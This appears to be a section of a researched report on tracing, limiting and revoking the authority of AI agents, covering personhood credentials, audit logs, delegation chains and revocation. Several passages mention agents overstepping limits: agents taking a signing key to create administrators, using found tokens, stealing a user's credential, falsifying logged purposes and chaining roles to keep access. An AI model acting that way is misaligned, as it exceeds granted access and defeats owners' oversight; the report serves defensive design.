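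These bounds require the honest part of the network to be well connected, so that a short random walk from friend to friend could end almost anywhere in it. Real communities are often more closed, and a small village may look much like a cluster of fake accounts. The bounds also depend on the number of links to honest users but do nothing to make those links hard to form. An agent that can chat patiently with thousands of strangers may form many.

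Adler and colleagues also point out that acquaintances can confirm that somebody is real, but not that she has only one account. A person with separate circles at work and at church could get a credential through each.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that proves its holder is a person, and a different person from everyone else who holds one from the same issuer. It doesn't reveal her name. The issuer could be a government, a company or a nonprofit, and the method could be biometric or use existing documents. If the issuer uses passports, the pottery owner would enrol like this:

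1. She shows the issuer her passport.
2. The issuer checks that nobody has used that passport number to enrol before. It records the number as used, but not which credential she receives.
3. Her phone creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.

She then opens an account with a hosting company:

4. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the company that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The company doesn't learn which.
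5. Her phone also computes a number, called a nullifier, from her credential and the name of the company. The proof has to show that she computed it correctly, or she could invent a new number for each account.
6. The company stores the nullifier and refuses to open another account once the same number has appeared as often as it allows.

If k is her private key and s is the service, the nullifier is N = f(k, s). She gets the same N whenever she returns to the same service, so the service can count her accounts. Another service sees a different N, and neither can compute k from the N it sees. The two services can't match their records by comparing nullifiers, even with the issuer's help.

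If a company allows m accounts per credential, one person can get at most q × m from it with her own credential, however large B is. The limit is looser if the company accepts credentials from several issuers. With three issuers and one account per credential, she could have three accounts.

The privacy rules also prevent anyone from setting a limit across companies. If the owner's agent opened one account at each of 60 providers, it would stay within every provider's limit, and no provider could detect the other accounts from the credential.

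### Agents that act for a verified person

Adler and colleagues suggest that agents could use their users' credentials to show that a real person is behind them. If an agent misbehaved, the service could suspend the user's ability to vouch for agents there. Anyone the agent harmed still wouldn't know whom to sue, because the credential doesn't identify the user.

World, an identity company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, has put a version of this on the market. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their World ID to agents. World launched it in March 2026. A check takes five steps, according to AI CERTs:

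1. The user links her World ID to a wallet, which holds a secret key. A registry called AgentBook records that the wallet belongs to a verified person.
2. Her agent asks a website for something, and the website replies with a challenge.
3. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's key.
4. The website checks the signature and gets an anonymous identifier for the person from AgentBook.
5. It adds the request to that person's total and decides whether to allow it.

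The search company Exa uses AgentKit to give away searches. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* says each verified person gets 100 free requests a month "across all agents they back", so a user with 50 agents gets no more free requests than a user with one. The limit covers only free use, and after that an agent can pay for as many searches as it can afford.

World also ran a demonstration on Shopify in which agents bought 500 hats for people in four countries, with a limit of one per verified person. Unchained reports that using extra agents didn't make anyone eligible for extra hats. This shows that the limit works when people use the system as intended. It was a weak test of resistance to fraud, since few people would buy a stranger's identity to get a hat.

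AgentKit shows that a verified person linked the agent to her World ID, but not that she wanted or even knew about a particular purchase. According to Unchained, the user generates an API key to connect an agent. If that key is a bearer token, as most API keys are, anyone who copies it could act as an agent she backs and use up her allowance. Privacy may also be weaker than Adler and colleagues want, because an agent that signs with the same wallet everywhere shows every website the same address, which the websites could use to match their records.

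Another approach is to identify the company that runs the bot. In Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare supports, the operator publishes a public key and the bot signs its requests with the matching private key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, so a website can tell the real agent from an impostor. But the signature identifies OpenAI, not the user, so a limit of one account per signing key would allow a single account for all of ChatGPT's users. Someone who runs her own agents, however, can create as many keys as she likes for almost nothing.

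### Renting, exclusion, surveillance and power

People can sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can open unlimited accounts, where people pass the check and hand the accounts to bots. A limit makes each credential less useful to a buyer and gives its holder more to lose, since she can't get another from the same issuer. Issuers can also make credentials expire quickly, so a buyer has to keep going back to the seller.

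These measures raise the price of a credential, but a buyer can use one credential at every service that accepts it. A buyer who pays $20 for one loses money if she uses it only at a hosting company that gives away $5. If 60 companies accept it and each allows one account, she pays about 33 cents per account, not much more than the average American phone verification code costs. Broad adoption makes the credential more convenient for honest users but also more valuable to steal, so short expiry matters more, though frequent renewal is a nuisance for everybody.

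A person's own agent may also steal their credential. If the pottery owner kept hers on the laptop where her coding agent runs, the agent might use it without asking her, and if a service then suspended the credential, she would be locked out. It would be safer on a phone that asks for her approval each time.

Any check of this kind also excludes some people. Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identity document. They recommend accepting several issuers and making the credential optional for basic services. Both suggestions are sensible, but each additional issuer lets some people hold another credential, and an optional check doesn't limit how many accounts someone can register without it. A company could give unverified customers a much smaller q. That would help people without a passport, but it would also let an attacker collect many small quotas.

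The credential protects privacy better than sending a passport scan to every website, which services may otherwise demand. Websites can still recognise visitors by their browsers, though, and a dishonest service could get users to upload their documents by pretending the credential needs renewing. Without a record connecting a person to her credential, the issuer will struggle to cancel a stolen one, but somebody may steal that record or force the issuer to hand it over.

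Issuers would hold considerable power. A government could deny credentials to dissidents, and any issuer could add keys for nonexistent people to its list and use them itself. A thief who broke into the issuer's systems could do the same, much as the agents that took Artifactory's signing key could create administrators. Websites couldn't easily spot the fake keys, because the proofs hide which key each visitor holds. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. An auditor could at least compare the number of valid keys with the number of people who enrolled.

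There are still few issuers to choose from. World's system was the largest of its kind in July 2024, with 6 million sign-ups, and several governments had investigated it or restricted its data collection. Altman also runs OpenAI, whose agents are part of the reason websites might want such a check. Two of the paper's three corresponding authors, Adler and Hitzig, listed OpenAI among their affiliations, though the paper says it doesn't endorse World or any other system. Governments can be issuers too, and British Columbia's already issues a similar credential.

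### How many accounts, and what each may do

A limit on the number of accounts does not restrict what each account can do. The pottery agent needs only one hosting account to replace the live site or run up a bill. Even a perfect check on new customers would not have disabled the tokens that OpenAI's agents found and used at Hugging Face.

Limits on the number of identities can also conflict with limits on permissions, because each program needs its own identity to have its own narrow role. If a provider allowed only one identity per customer, the page designer and the database builder would have to share it, and each would get the other's permissions.

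Exa's rule avoids this by counting requests per person instead of capping the number of agents. A cloud provider could do the same. The pottery owner could then create a separate identity for every program, and all of them would draw on one quota in her name. The provider would still have to set each identity's permissions separately, since a shared quota of 20 machines doesn't determine which identities may read the backups.

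## Tracing who created which account, key or machine

A cloud provider can count all the pottery shop's programs against one quota only if it knows they belong to the same owner. The owner also needs to know who created a storage key she doesn't recognise, and why, before she can safely cancel it.

### What a complete record contains

Tracing is easiest when a system records each new thing at the moment of creation. For the storage key, a complete record would look something like this:

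| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Thing created | Storage key AKIA-88 |
| Creator | The coding agent, in the session that began at 09:02 |
| Credential used | Temporary cloud credential ASIA-41 |
| Root grant | The owner's task 17, to build a web shop and put it online |
| Time | Tuesday, 09:14 |
| Purpose | Let the shop load its photographs |
| Responsible person | The pottery owner |

Records need separate entries for the creator and the credential it used, because agents can share or steal credentials. The creator's entry should identify one running copy of an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs that distinguish otherwise identical subagents, since they all share the same model or product name.

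*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that one missing field can make it impossible to check whether an agent followed a rule. Suppose the rule is that a person must approve every new key. If no log entry has a field for approval, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

Developers can easily leave out the field that names the person who started the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for requests between agents, which lists the caller, the recipient, the permissions used and the ID of the parent task. An investigator can use that ID to trace a subagent's task to its parent, but would have to look elsewhere for the person who started the work, because the sample has no field for it. *SARC* (2026) also warns that if a main agent's log reduces a worker's output to "the agent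 decided X", nobody can tell a delegated decision from an autonomous one.

### The audit log inside one cloud

AWS records requests in a service called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, an entry can include the type of identity that made the request, its name, the ID of the credential and, for temporary credentials, the role that issued them. Here is a shortened and invented log for the pottery shop, in which the agent's role is called ShopAgent:

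```
1 09:02 AssumeRole       by user owner
        role ShopAgent, source owner+task17
        -> credential ASIA-41
2 09:14 CreateAccessKey  by ShopAgent, ASIA-41
        -> key AKIA-88 for user shop-storage
3 09:20 RunInstances     by ShopAgent, ASIA-41
        -> machine i-07, role BackupReader
4 09:45 DeleteTable      by ShopAgent, ASIA-41
5 11:05 GetObject        by BackupReader, session i-07
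        file backups/customers
6 11:40 PutObject        by user shop-storage, AKIA-88
        file photos/vase.jpg
```

Suppose the owner wants to know who read the backups in line 5. The session name there is the machine's ID, which leads her to line 3, where somebody used credential ASIA-41 to start that machine. In line 1, AWS issued that credential to the agent's session, which the owner had opened herself. She can trace the storage key in line 6 back through line 2 in the same way.

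Line 4 is harder to trace because the agent and the database builder share a credential, so either could have deleted the table. The software that launches subagents could avoid this problem by opening a separate session for each one. Lines 5 and 6 might also be missing, because CloudTrail records reads and writes of individual files only if the customer turns that on and pays for it.

The `source` entry in line 1 is a source identity, a short text that AWS attaches to a session. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change it during the session and that it persists when the session takes on further roles. Alibaba Cloud, which has the same feature, explains that an ordinary session name isn't enough. If user A takes on role B and then role C, the name may change at each step, and later entries then don't show the original user.

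A source identity can have at most 64 characters, which is enough for a name and a task number but hardly enough to describe a purpose. AWS doesn't check that the text is true. If the agent opens its own sessions, it could enter somebody else's name unless an administrator has written a policy that accepts only certain values. AWS gives an example policy that requires the source identity to match the user's own name.

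The source identity is also absent from lines 5 and 6, because the machine got its credentials from AWS's machine service, outside the agent's session, and the storage key belongs to a user who has no session. CloudTrail also omits the source identity when an AWS service carries out an action on a person's behalf. In these cases an investigator has to match machine IDs and key IDs, as above, which fails if the earlier entry is gone. AWS's free event history goes back 90 days, but a storage key with no expiry date can remain valid for longer. The owner should therefore save the log elsewhere from the start.

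If an AWS account tries to assume a role in someone else's account and AWS refuses, the attempt doesn't appear in the role owner's log, according to AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail*.

### Creator tags and owner references

A label on the account, key or machine saves the owner from searching the log. AWS can add a tag called `aws:createdBy` to resources in some services, but the tag is meant for billing and AWS adds it only on a best-effort basis. The owner could also have the agent add its own tags, such as `task=17`. These help the owner find forgotten machines, but an agent with permission to edit tags can also remove them or copy them onto unrelated resources.

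Kubernetes records which object owns another in a field called an owner reference. To run three copies of a program, a user can create an object called a Deployment. Kubernetes then creates a ReplicaSet to maintain the copies, and the ReplicaSet creates three pods, one for each copy. Each pod has an owner reference to the ReplicaSet, and the ReplicaSet has one to the Deployment. The reference includes the owner's unique ID, so a later object with the same name can't be mistaken for the owner.

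Kubernetes uses these references to clean up pods whose owner is gone. They record which object a pod depends on, not which person or agent asked for it. The chain in this example ends at the Deployment, so an investigator must check the cluster's audit log to find out who created the Deployment. A pod that an agent starts directly may have no owner reference.

### Where the pottery shop's trail breaks

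With CloudTrail fully switched on, the owner can trace two of the seven things her agent created:

| Created thing | What the cloud log establishes | Where the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key | The agent's session created it for task 17 | Nothing shows who holds a copy |
| Machine | The agent's session started it for task 17 | Nothing shows why it got the BackupReader role |
| Database builder | Somebody used the agent's credential | The log can't separate it from the agent |
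| Hosting account | Nothing | At the hosting company's sign-up page |
| Publishing key | Nothing | Inside the hosting account |
| Page designer | Nothing, if it uses only the publishing key | At the hosting company, which sees only the key |
| Tester | Nothing | In the agent software, if that keeps a log |

### Tracing backwards from something suspicious

The owner may not know which log line to start from. She may only notice that a file of customer addresses was on the public website at noon. Investigators of ordinary break-ins have the same problem, and a tool from 2003 called BackTracker, which *SherAgent* (2026) places at the start of this line of research, automates the search:

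1. Put the suspicious object in a graph, with the time by which it was already wrong.
2. Read the log from the latest event to the earliest.
3. If an event could have affected an object in the graph before that object's time, add whatever caused the event. Give the new object the time of the event.
4. Continue to the beginning of the log.

Applied to the address file, the search would run as follows:

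| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | The resizer changes the file | Ignore: too late |
| 11:55 | The agent sends the machine a new program | Ignore: the machine isn't in the graph yet |
| 11:50 | The machine writes the file | Add the machine, with time 11:50 |
| 11:05 | The machine reads the backups | Add the backups |
| 09:20 | The agent starts the machine | Add the agent, with time 09:20 |
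| 09:10 | The agent reads a stranger's e-mail | Add the e-mail |

The new program at 11:55 can't have caused something the machine did at 11:50, so reading backwards excludes it automatically. The e-mail stays in because it might have contained an instruction, though it might equally have been a question about glazes.

The search finds possible causes, and their number grows quickly. If each object has r possible causes, going back k steps can produce r^k of them, or 64,000 when r = 40 and k = 3. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that such graphs can exceed a million connections, while managers who handle security alerts said they would like graphs with about 10 to 100.

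In one real break-in, BackTracker's log covered 155,344 objects over 24 hours. The backward search reduced them to 5,281, and filtering rules reduced those to 24. The rules left out, for example, a history file that every command window reads and writes, because it linked all the windows to one another. But an intruder could use such a file on purpose, so filtering may remove a link that was part of the attack.

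An AI agent makes the problem worse. *HADES* (2024) attributes much of the growth to long-running programs, because a cautious analyst has to treat every input as a possible cause of every later output. An agent that has read 200 documents in one conversation is such a program, and nobody can reliably tell from the log which document led it to start the machine. *HADES* divides activity by login session to reduce false links. The owner could do something similar by starting a fresh agent session for each task, but would then have to explain the shop again each time.

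Missing records also make tracing difficult. According to *SherAgent*, methods that depend on an unbroken path cannot continue when an object or link is missing. The pottery shop's records have several such gaps.

### Identities for agents

The large cloud providers now offer identities designed for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents separately from people and ordinary programs and lets a company name a human sponsor responsible for each one. Amazon and Google also offer separate identities for agents built on their platforms. An agent with its own identity no longer acts under an employee's login, but twenty copies of it may still be hard to tell apart, and so may the subagents it launches.

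NIST, the American standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 and asked for public comments on securing agents. In August, Fisher argued in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future* (2026), that agents need a strong identity foundation.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs that would work across companies, with one for each instance of an AI system, which roughly means each chat session. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and could include information such as past incidents, the company running the system, and which instances created this one or were created by it. In the paper's example, a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and it launches many descendants, each of which targets a different person. If every descendant's ID links to the original's, an investigator who catches one can find the rest.

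An ID is useful only if a service can check it. Encryption in transit protects against an attacker altering the ID on its way to the service, and a digital signature protects against one inventing an ID and attributing it to a reputable company. To prevent an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, a signature must tie the ID to each message the agent sends. Even then, somebody may steal the signing key. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users.

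A unique identifier doesn't necessarily lead to a person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours decentralised identifiers, which software generates cryptographically without a central provider. Two agents won't accidentally get the same identifier, but the identifiers alone do nothing to prevent a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that names, for each agent, a legal person responsible for it and the documents that define its authority. The EU already requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, but most agents probably fall outside that rule, according to the paper. A register would also have to stay current when an agent launches 50 subagents in a morning. If it lists only the first agent, the company running that agent has to keep its own record of the subagents.

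### Chains of signed delegations

SentinelAgent, a prototype for American government agencies, records every delegation as it happens. In the design that Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, describes, agents can't issue tokens themselves. They ask a central service, which contains no language model to decide requests:

1. A person states a goal, and the service issues the first token with permissions based on that person's role.
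2. An agent that wants help names the recipient, the task and the permissions it wants to pass on.
3. The service checks the request and refuses any permission that the agent lacks.
4. It issues a new token containing a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short string computed from the token's contents, and any change to those contents produces a different string.
5. To trace an action, an investigator follows the hashes back, one token at a time, until she reaches the person.

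This took well under a millisecond in tests, including on a chain of 33 tokens. In a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the system stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 legitimate requests. The benchmark results are limited evidence, because Patil wrote both the defence and the benchmark, and designed each kind of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. He acknowledges this and says an outside benchmark would be stronger evidence.

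The recorded purpose is the weakest part. The service compares each new task with the person's original goal, but this check alone caught only 13% of attacks that used careful paraphrasing. Other checks stopped those attacks from doing anything forbidden. But the agent writes the purpose field itself, so an investigator who reads "compile outreach data" there can't tell from that entry whether it was the real purpose.

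Patil notes that all the guarantees fail if somebody compromises the central service. The prototype signs tokens with an HMAC, as macaroons do, so any outside auditor able to check them could also forge them. Agents that cooperate through some other channel, as OpenAI's did on their message board, remain an open problem.

### How many organisations can trace their agents

Few companies claim to have records this good. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata Identity, in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Patil cites what appears to be the same survey and reports that only 23% of the 285 IT and security professionals sampled had a formal strategy for agent identity. The alliance's surveys usually have a commercial sponsor, so Strata probably paid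 for this one. Strata sells identity software, which gave it an interest in finding a problem. The respondents were also describing their own organisations, and nobody tested their logs.

According to *HDP* (2026), the 2025 AI Agent Index found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems signs its requests cryptographically. Similarly, Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protect their records against undetected changes.

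### What the logs still can't settle

Shared credentials, as in line 4, are the most common gap. In an O'Reilly article, a writer who is developing the Agent Identity Protocol as a remedy makes the same complaint about shared service accounts. After OpenAI's agents shared their Artifactory credential, investigators had to use transcripts to find out which agent had done what.

Different companies also keep separate logs. Suppose an agent at one company delegates to an agent at a second, which delegates to an agent at a third. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no standard makes the three logs consistent or lets an investigator match their entries. In the pottery shop example, AWS's log and the hosting company's may have little in common except the time and perhaps an internet address, and dozens of agents can share one address.

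An account that the owner has never heard of is harder to trace, because she doesn't know whose log to ask for. The agent used the business's e-mail address, so her best evidence may be a welcome message in the mailbox and the first bill at the end of the month. If the tester had signed up somewhere with a throwaway address and a free plan, she would have neither. To catch that, she would have to send the tester's web traffic through a program that records every site it visits.

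The agent may also be able to change the record. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

- **None:** anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- **Append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- **Hash-chained:** each entry depends on the one before, so a change breaks the chain.
- **Signed:** an outsider can verify the entries without trusting the system that made them.

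They found that checking each action before it runs, and keeping a record that reveals tampering, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A log that the agent keeps itself on the owner's laptop is at the lowest level. The owner could move up by having AWS send its log to a second account that the agent can't reach, and by adding a rule to ShopCeiling that stops the agent from switching logging off. BackTracker used the same idea, keeping its logger outside the virtual machine it monitored. None of these levels helps if the agent records a false purpose or acts where nothing is logged.

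### The privacy cost

A log complete enough to settle every question about the agent would also describe the owner's business in detail, including her customers' messages, her instructions, what she bought and when she worked. Logs can also collect secrets by accident. People sometimes type their password in the user name box, so when a sign-in fails because the user name is wrong, AWS hides what was typed there.

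Chan and colleagues suggest showing different parts of an ID to different parties. A hosting company might see that an agent has a verified user, while only a public authority could learn the user's name. They warn that this information is hard to contain once someone has it, and that a data breach or court case could expose it. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in financial transactions. They would still let agents without IDs use services.

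Complete tracing also conflicts with personhood credentials, which give a user a different number at every service so that no two services can match their records. An investigator needs that match to follow an agent from the cloud provider to the hosting company. As a compromise, the company that runs the agent could keep the table connecting the numbers and open it only to investigate a particular incident. The hosting company would then learn nothing about the user's other accounts, but the company running the agent would have a list of all of them.

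## Withdrawing authority that has been passed on

Once the pottery owner has traced an unfamiliar key to her agent, she can cancel the key. But the agent may already have passed the same access to others, and some of them may also have received it from someone else. She has to decide who should lose access, and then every service involved has to stop accepting the old grants.

### Recursive revocation in databases

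In the 1970s, database designers worked on who should lose access when a grant is revoked. In System R, an IBM database, the creator of a table could grant other users rights over it, with or without permission to pass them on. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, define revoking a grant as returning everyone's permissions to what they would have been if the grant had never been made.

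Suppose the creator of a table of orders has let both A and D read it and pass that right on. Then:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | A grants the right to B, who may pass it on |
| 20 | B grants it to C |
| 30 | D grants it to B, who may pass it on |
| 40 | A revokes its grant to B |

B keeps access because it still has D's grant. C loses access because without A's grant, B would have had nothing to pass on at time 20. The database can work this out without replaying the whole history. It finds the earliest remaining grant that lets B pass the right on, which dates from time 30, and cancels every grant B made before then. It then repeats the procedure recursively for each user who lost a grant.

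Comparing grant times also prevents users from keeping access only because they have granted it to each other. Suppose D had never granted B anything, but C had granted the right back to B at time 25. If the database checked only whether B had another grant, B and C would both keep access after A revoked its grant. When the database compares times, it finds that B's remaining grant came too late to support B's grant to C at time 20, so C loses access, and then B does too.

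System R originally stored only the earlier of two identical grants, a flaw that Ronald Fagin corrected in 1978 by keeping both. Suppose that B, after receiving D's grant, grants the right to C a second time at time 35. C should then keep access when A revokes, but the original design would find only the grant from time 20 and cut C off.

Even when the database applies the rule correctly, the result may not be what anyone wants. In the first example, B can give C access again at time 41, so the revocation may only interrupt C's access. Griffiths and Wade were also concerned that the outcome depends on the timing of D's grant, a grant A may not know about. If D had made it at time 15, C would have kept access throughout. They suggest letting A label its grant, so that anything B passed on under the same label would end when A revoked, whatever other grants B held.

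Whether revocation should cascade, deleting the permissions a user handed out as well as her own, depends partly on the reason for it. If she has abused her rights, it makes sense to delete the permissions she handed out, as *Revocation postulates* points out. If she has only moved to another department, her colleagues probably still need theirs. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a second kind of revocation, which doesn't cascade.

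In 2001, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues classified revocation schemes by three choices, which *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014) sets out:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only B loses access | Global: so does everyone who got it through B |
| Dominance | Weak: B keeps grants from other people | Strong: B also loses grants from people whose own rights depend on the revoker |
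| Resilience | Deletion: the grant disappears | Denial: the grant stays on record, but a prohibition makes it inactive |

The choices combine into eight schemes. Griffiths and Wade's is global and weak, and works by deletion. If the pottery agent had followed a stranger's instructions, the owner would probably want a global, strong denial, so that a helper couldn't restore the agent's access with a new grant. But denials can make it hard to work out who has access. Cramer, Van Hertum and Lapauw (2016), in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, proved that one version leads to a problem with no known fast general method.

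### Intermediaries that the giver can switch off

A capability system keeps no list of who has access, so a giver who may want to withdraw access later can hand out a reference to a forwarder like Miller's and then switch the forwarder off.

Forwarders can also form a chain. Suppose the owner gives the agent forwarder 1, which leads to the shop's storage. The agent gives the page designer forwarder 2, which leads to forwarder 1, and the page designer gives the resizer forwarder 3, which leads to forwarder 2. If the owner switches off forwarder 1, all three lose access at once. If the agent switches off forwarder 2, only the page designer and the resizer lose access. Nobody needs to know how many copies of each reference exist, because every copy of a reference goes through the same forwarder.

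Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, proposes a similar arrangement for web services:

1. The user leaves her credentials for each service with a delegation server.
2. The server gives her agent a token that lists the permitted operations. The token doesn't contain the credentials, and it works only together with the agent's private key.
3. To do something, the agent sends the token to the server, which checks it and calls the service with the stored credential.
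4. The server passes the service's response back to the agent.

Sweeney writes that no existing standard can revoke a tree of agents in under a second. In his proposal, an individual Internet-Draft, every subagent gets a narrower token from the same server, so that server can refuse the whole tree once the user revokes authority. The proposal gives up the convenience of tokens that agents can narrow without contacting anyone.

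An intermediary controls only what passes through it. If the pottery agent used Sweeney's server to create a storage key and the server returned the key in its response, the agent would have a credential that works without the server. To prevent this, the server would have to remove keys from responses and store them itself.

Withdrawing authority also can't recall data. Griffiths and Wade said they would not try to stop authorised users from copying data into tables that others could read. An agent that has downloaded the customer list still has it after every forwarder has been switched off, and it may have sent e-mails or placed orders that nobody can undo.

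### How services find out about a revocation

Most web services accept keys and tokens directly, and they find out that a grant has ended in one of four ways:

| Method | How it works | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token contains an end time | Up to the token's remaining life | Nobody can end it sooner |
| Central check | The service asks the issuer at every use | Almost none | An outage at the issuer affects every service |
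| Revocation list | The service regularly downloads a list of cancelled tokens | Up to the time between downloads | The list can be old or incomplete |
| Shared signals | The issuer sends the service a message | Delivery time | The service has to take part |

Incomplete revocation lists are a familiar problem with website certificates. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) compares ways of revoking these certificates and gives only partial credit to schemes that distribute a manually selected subset of revocations.

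Shared signals are the newest of these methods. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that lets companies notify each other of security events in near real time. A related protocol lets the company that signs a user in send another service a command such as "Unauthorize", which ends the user's session there. If a business owner shut down an agent's identity, these messages could in principle reach every connected service within moments.

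South still describes revocation as "largely unsolved" for tokens that agents narrow offline, because there is no clear way to communicate a revocation down a chain of these tokens. The difficulty depends on who checks the tokens. A storage provider that issues macaroons also checks them, so it can reject the original key and every token derived from it. Cancelling only the page designer's branch is harder, since the provider may not know that the branch exists. If outside services check the tokens themselves, as Biscuit allows, the revocation must also reach each of those services.

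South also distinguishes revocation from removing an agent's identity. A revoked agent may keep its registration and its place on other companies' access lists, which could become useful to it again. Removing the identity means taking the agent off those lists and handing over or shutting down whatever it owned.

### Sessions that outlive a deleted key

Deleting a key doesn't necessarily end the sessions opened with it. The Non-Human & AI Identity Journal, a trade publication, warns that an agent may have exchanged its original token for other short-lived ones before anyone revokes it. At AWS, for example, a program can use a long-lived key to open a session under a role. The session has its own temporary credentials, which can last up to 12 hours, and deleting the original key doesn't cancel them.

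AWS does check a role's current policies at every request, so an administrator can end sessions early by adding a rule to each role that denies everything to sessions that began before a certain time. If the pottery owner added the rule only to ShopAgent, the machine would still have access through BackupReader. Adding it to BackupReader as well would block the machine only briefly, because AWS regularly gives a running machine new credentials. She would have to shut down the machine or remove the role from it.

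### How long authority can outlive revocation

Suppose each token lasts for a time T, and services accept it until it expires. Suppose too that any holder can issue a child token that lasts a further T, and that nobody checks whether the root grant still exists. The agent receives a new token just before the owner revokes, so it has access for almost T afterwards. Just before its token expires, it issues one to the page designer, which lasts until almost 2T. If eₖ is the latest possible expiry at depth k, measured from the moment of revocation, then

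e₁ = T and eₖ₊₁ = eₖ + T, so eₖ = kT

If no child may outlive its parent, then eₖ₊₁ ≤ eₖ, and every token in the chain expires within T. With tokens that last an hour and a revocation at noon, the latest times are:

| Holder | Depth | Each child gets a further hour | No child outlives its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| Page designer | 2 | 14:00 | 13:00 |
| Resizer | 3 | 15:00 | 13:00 |
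| Compression service | 4 | 16:00 | 13:00 |

Macaroons with an expiry caveat follow the stricter rule automatically, because the parent's caveat still applies to the child. With OAuth token exchange, the authorization server has to enforce the rule, or refuse to issue anything once the root grant is gone.

Short-lived tokens can add up to permanent access if each can be used to get a new one that outlasts it. At AWS, a session that assumes a second role gets new credentials that last up to an hour, however little time the first session had left. If two roles can each assume the other, a program can alternate between them every hour and keep its access long after the owner has deleted the key it started with. To stop it, the owner has to change the roles themselves.

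The damage also depends on how fast an agent works. If it makes v requests a second, its tokens last T seconds, and news of the revocation takes δ seconds to arrive, it can make up to v × (T + δ) requests after the owner revokes its authority. At two requests a second, with five-minute tokens and a ten-second delay, that is 620 requests. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead of the time, so a token good for 50 requests would allow at most 50. But this requires a shared count if several agents can use copies of the same token, and it doesn't prevent serious damage from a single request, such as one that deletes the backups.

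### Revoking a single delegation

Recent research on agents returns to the question of who should lose access. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that revocation should name a single delegation, or edge of the graph, and that an agent should lose authority only if every path from the root to it used that edge. If reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from the root in graph G, then revoking edge e removes

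reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Suppose the page designer and a newsletter agent both delegate to the resizer, and the owner withdraws the page designer's delegation. A system that cuts off everything downstream would stop the resizer, although the newsletter still needs it. Under VERA, the resizer keeps working. If the owner withdraws both delegations, the resizer should stop. Neither withdrawal would stop it alone, so a system that works out each effect separately would leave it running. On random graphs, systems that combined separate results this way failed to cut off at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

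VERA treats the earlier database example differently from Griffiths and Wade. C keeps its access after A revokes its grant, because a path still runs from D through B to C, and the formula does not depend on the order in which people made the grants. C avoids an interruption, but its access now depends on D's grant, even though D never agreed to share anything with C.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for agents. They withdrew 1,960 delegations one at a time and compared the results with their formula. Cutting off everything downstream gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases. Revoking only within one organisation was right in 49%, but in all 880 cases where the effects should have crossed into another organisation, it left at least one agent with authority it should have lost. VERA was necessarily right every time, because the formula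 defined the right answer. The other methods' failures are more informative, but Liu and colleagues chose the workflows, and real ones may share agents less often.

An outside service can check a revocation without asking a central authority, using signed records of who delegated to whom. Each agent's organisation signs a list of the delegations it has accepted, so a dishonest party can't hide a delegation path that survives the revocation. The check took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents, and the service runs it when a revocation notice arrives rather than at every request.

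VERA lets an agent keep its authority as long as one delegation path survives, so it doesn't suit tasks that need two people's approval. It also relies on another system to deliver revocation notices, so a service that hasn't received one will go on accepting the agent.

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) covers the period when an owner suspects an agent but hasn't revoked anything. Its model separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may use at the moment. If an agent higher up the chain seems compromised, the usable part can shrink for the agents below it while their credentials stay valid. For example, the resizer might still be able to read photographs but not change them. A warning about the resizer could also restrict what the page designer does with its results, without affecting the page designer's other work.

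This resembles a denial in the 2001 classification, because the grants stay in place and the owner can restore them after a false alarm. If a request depends on an agent about which the system has no recent information, the system refuses it by default. Khan and Syed support the model with proofs and worked examples but no experiments. The model needs another system to detect the compromise, and it works only where every request passes through a program that enforces its decisions.

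### Leases

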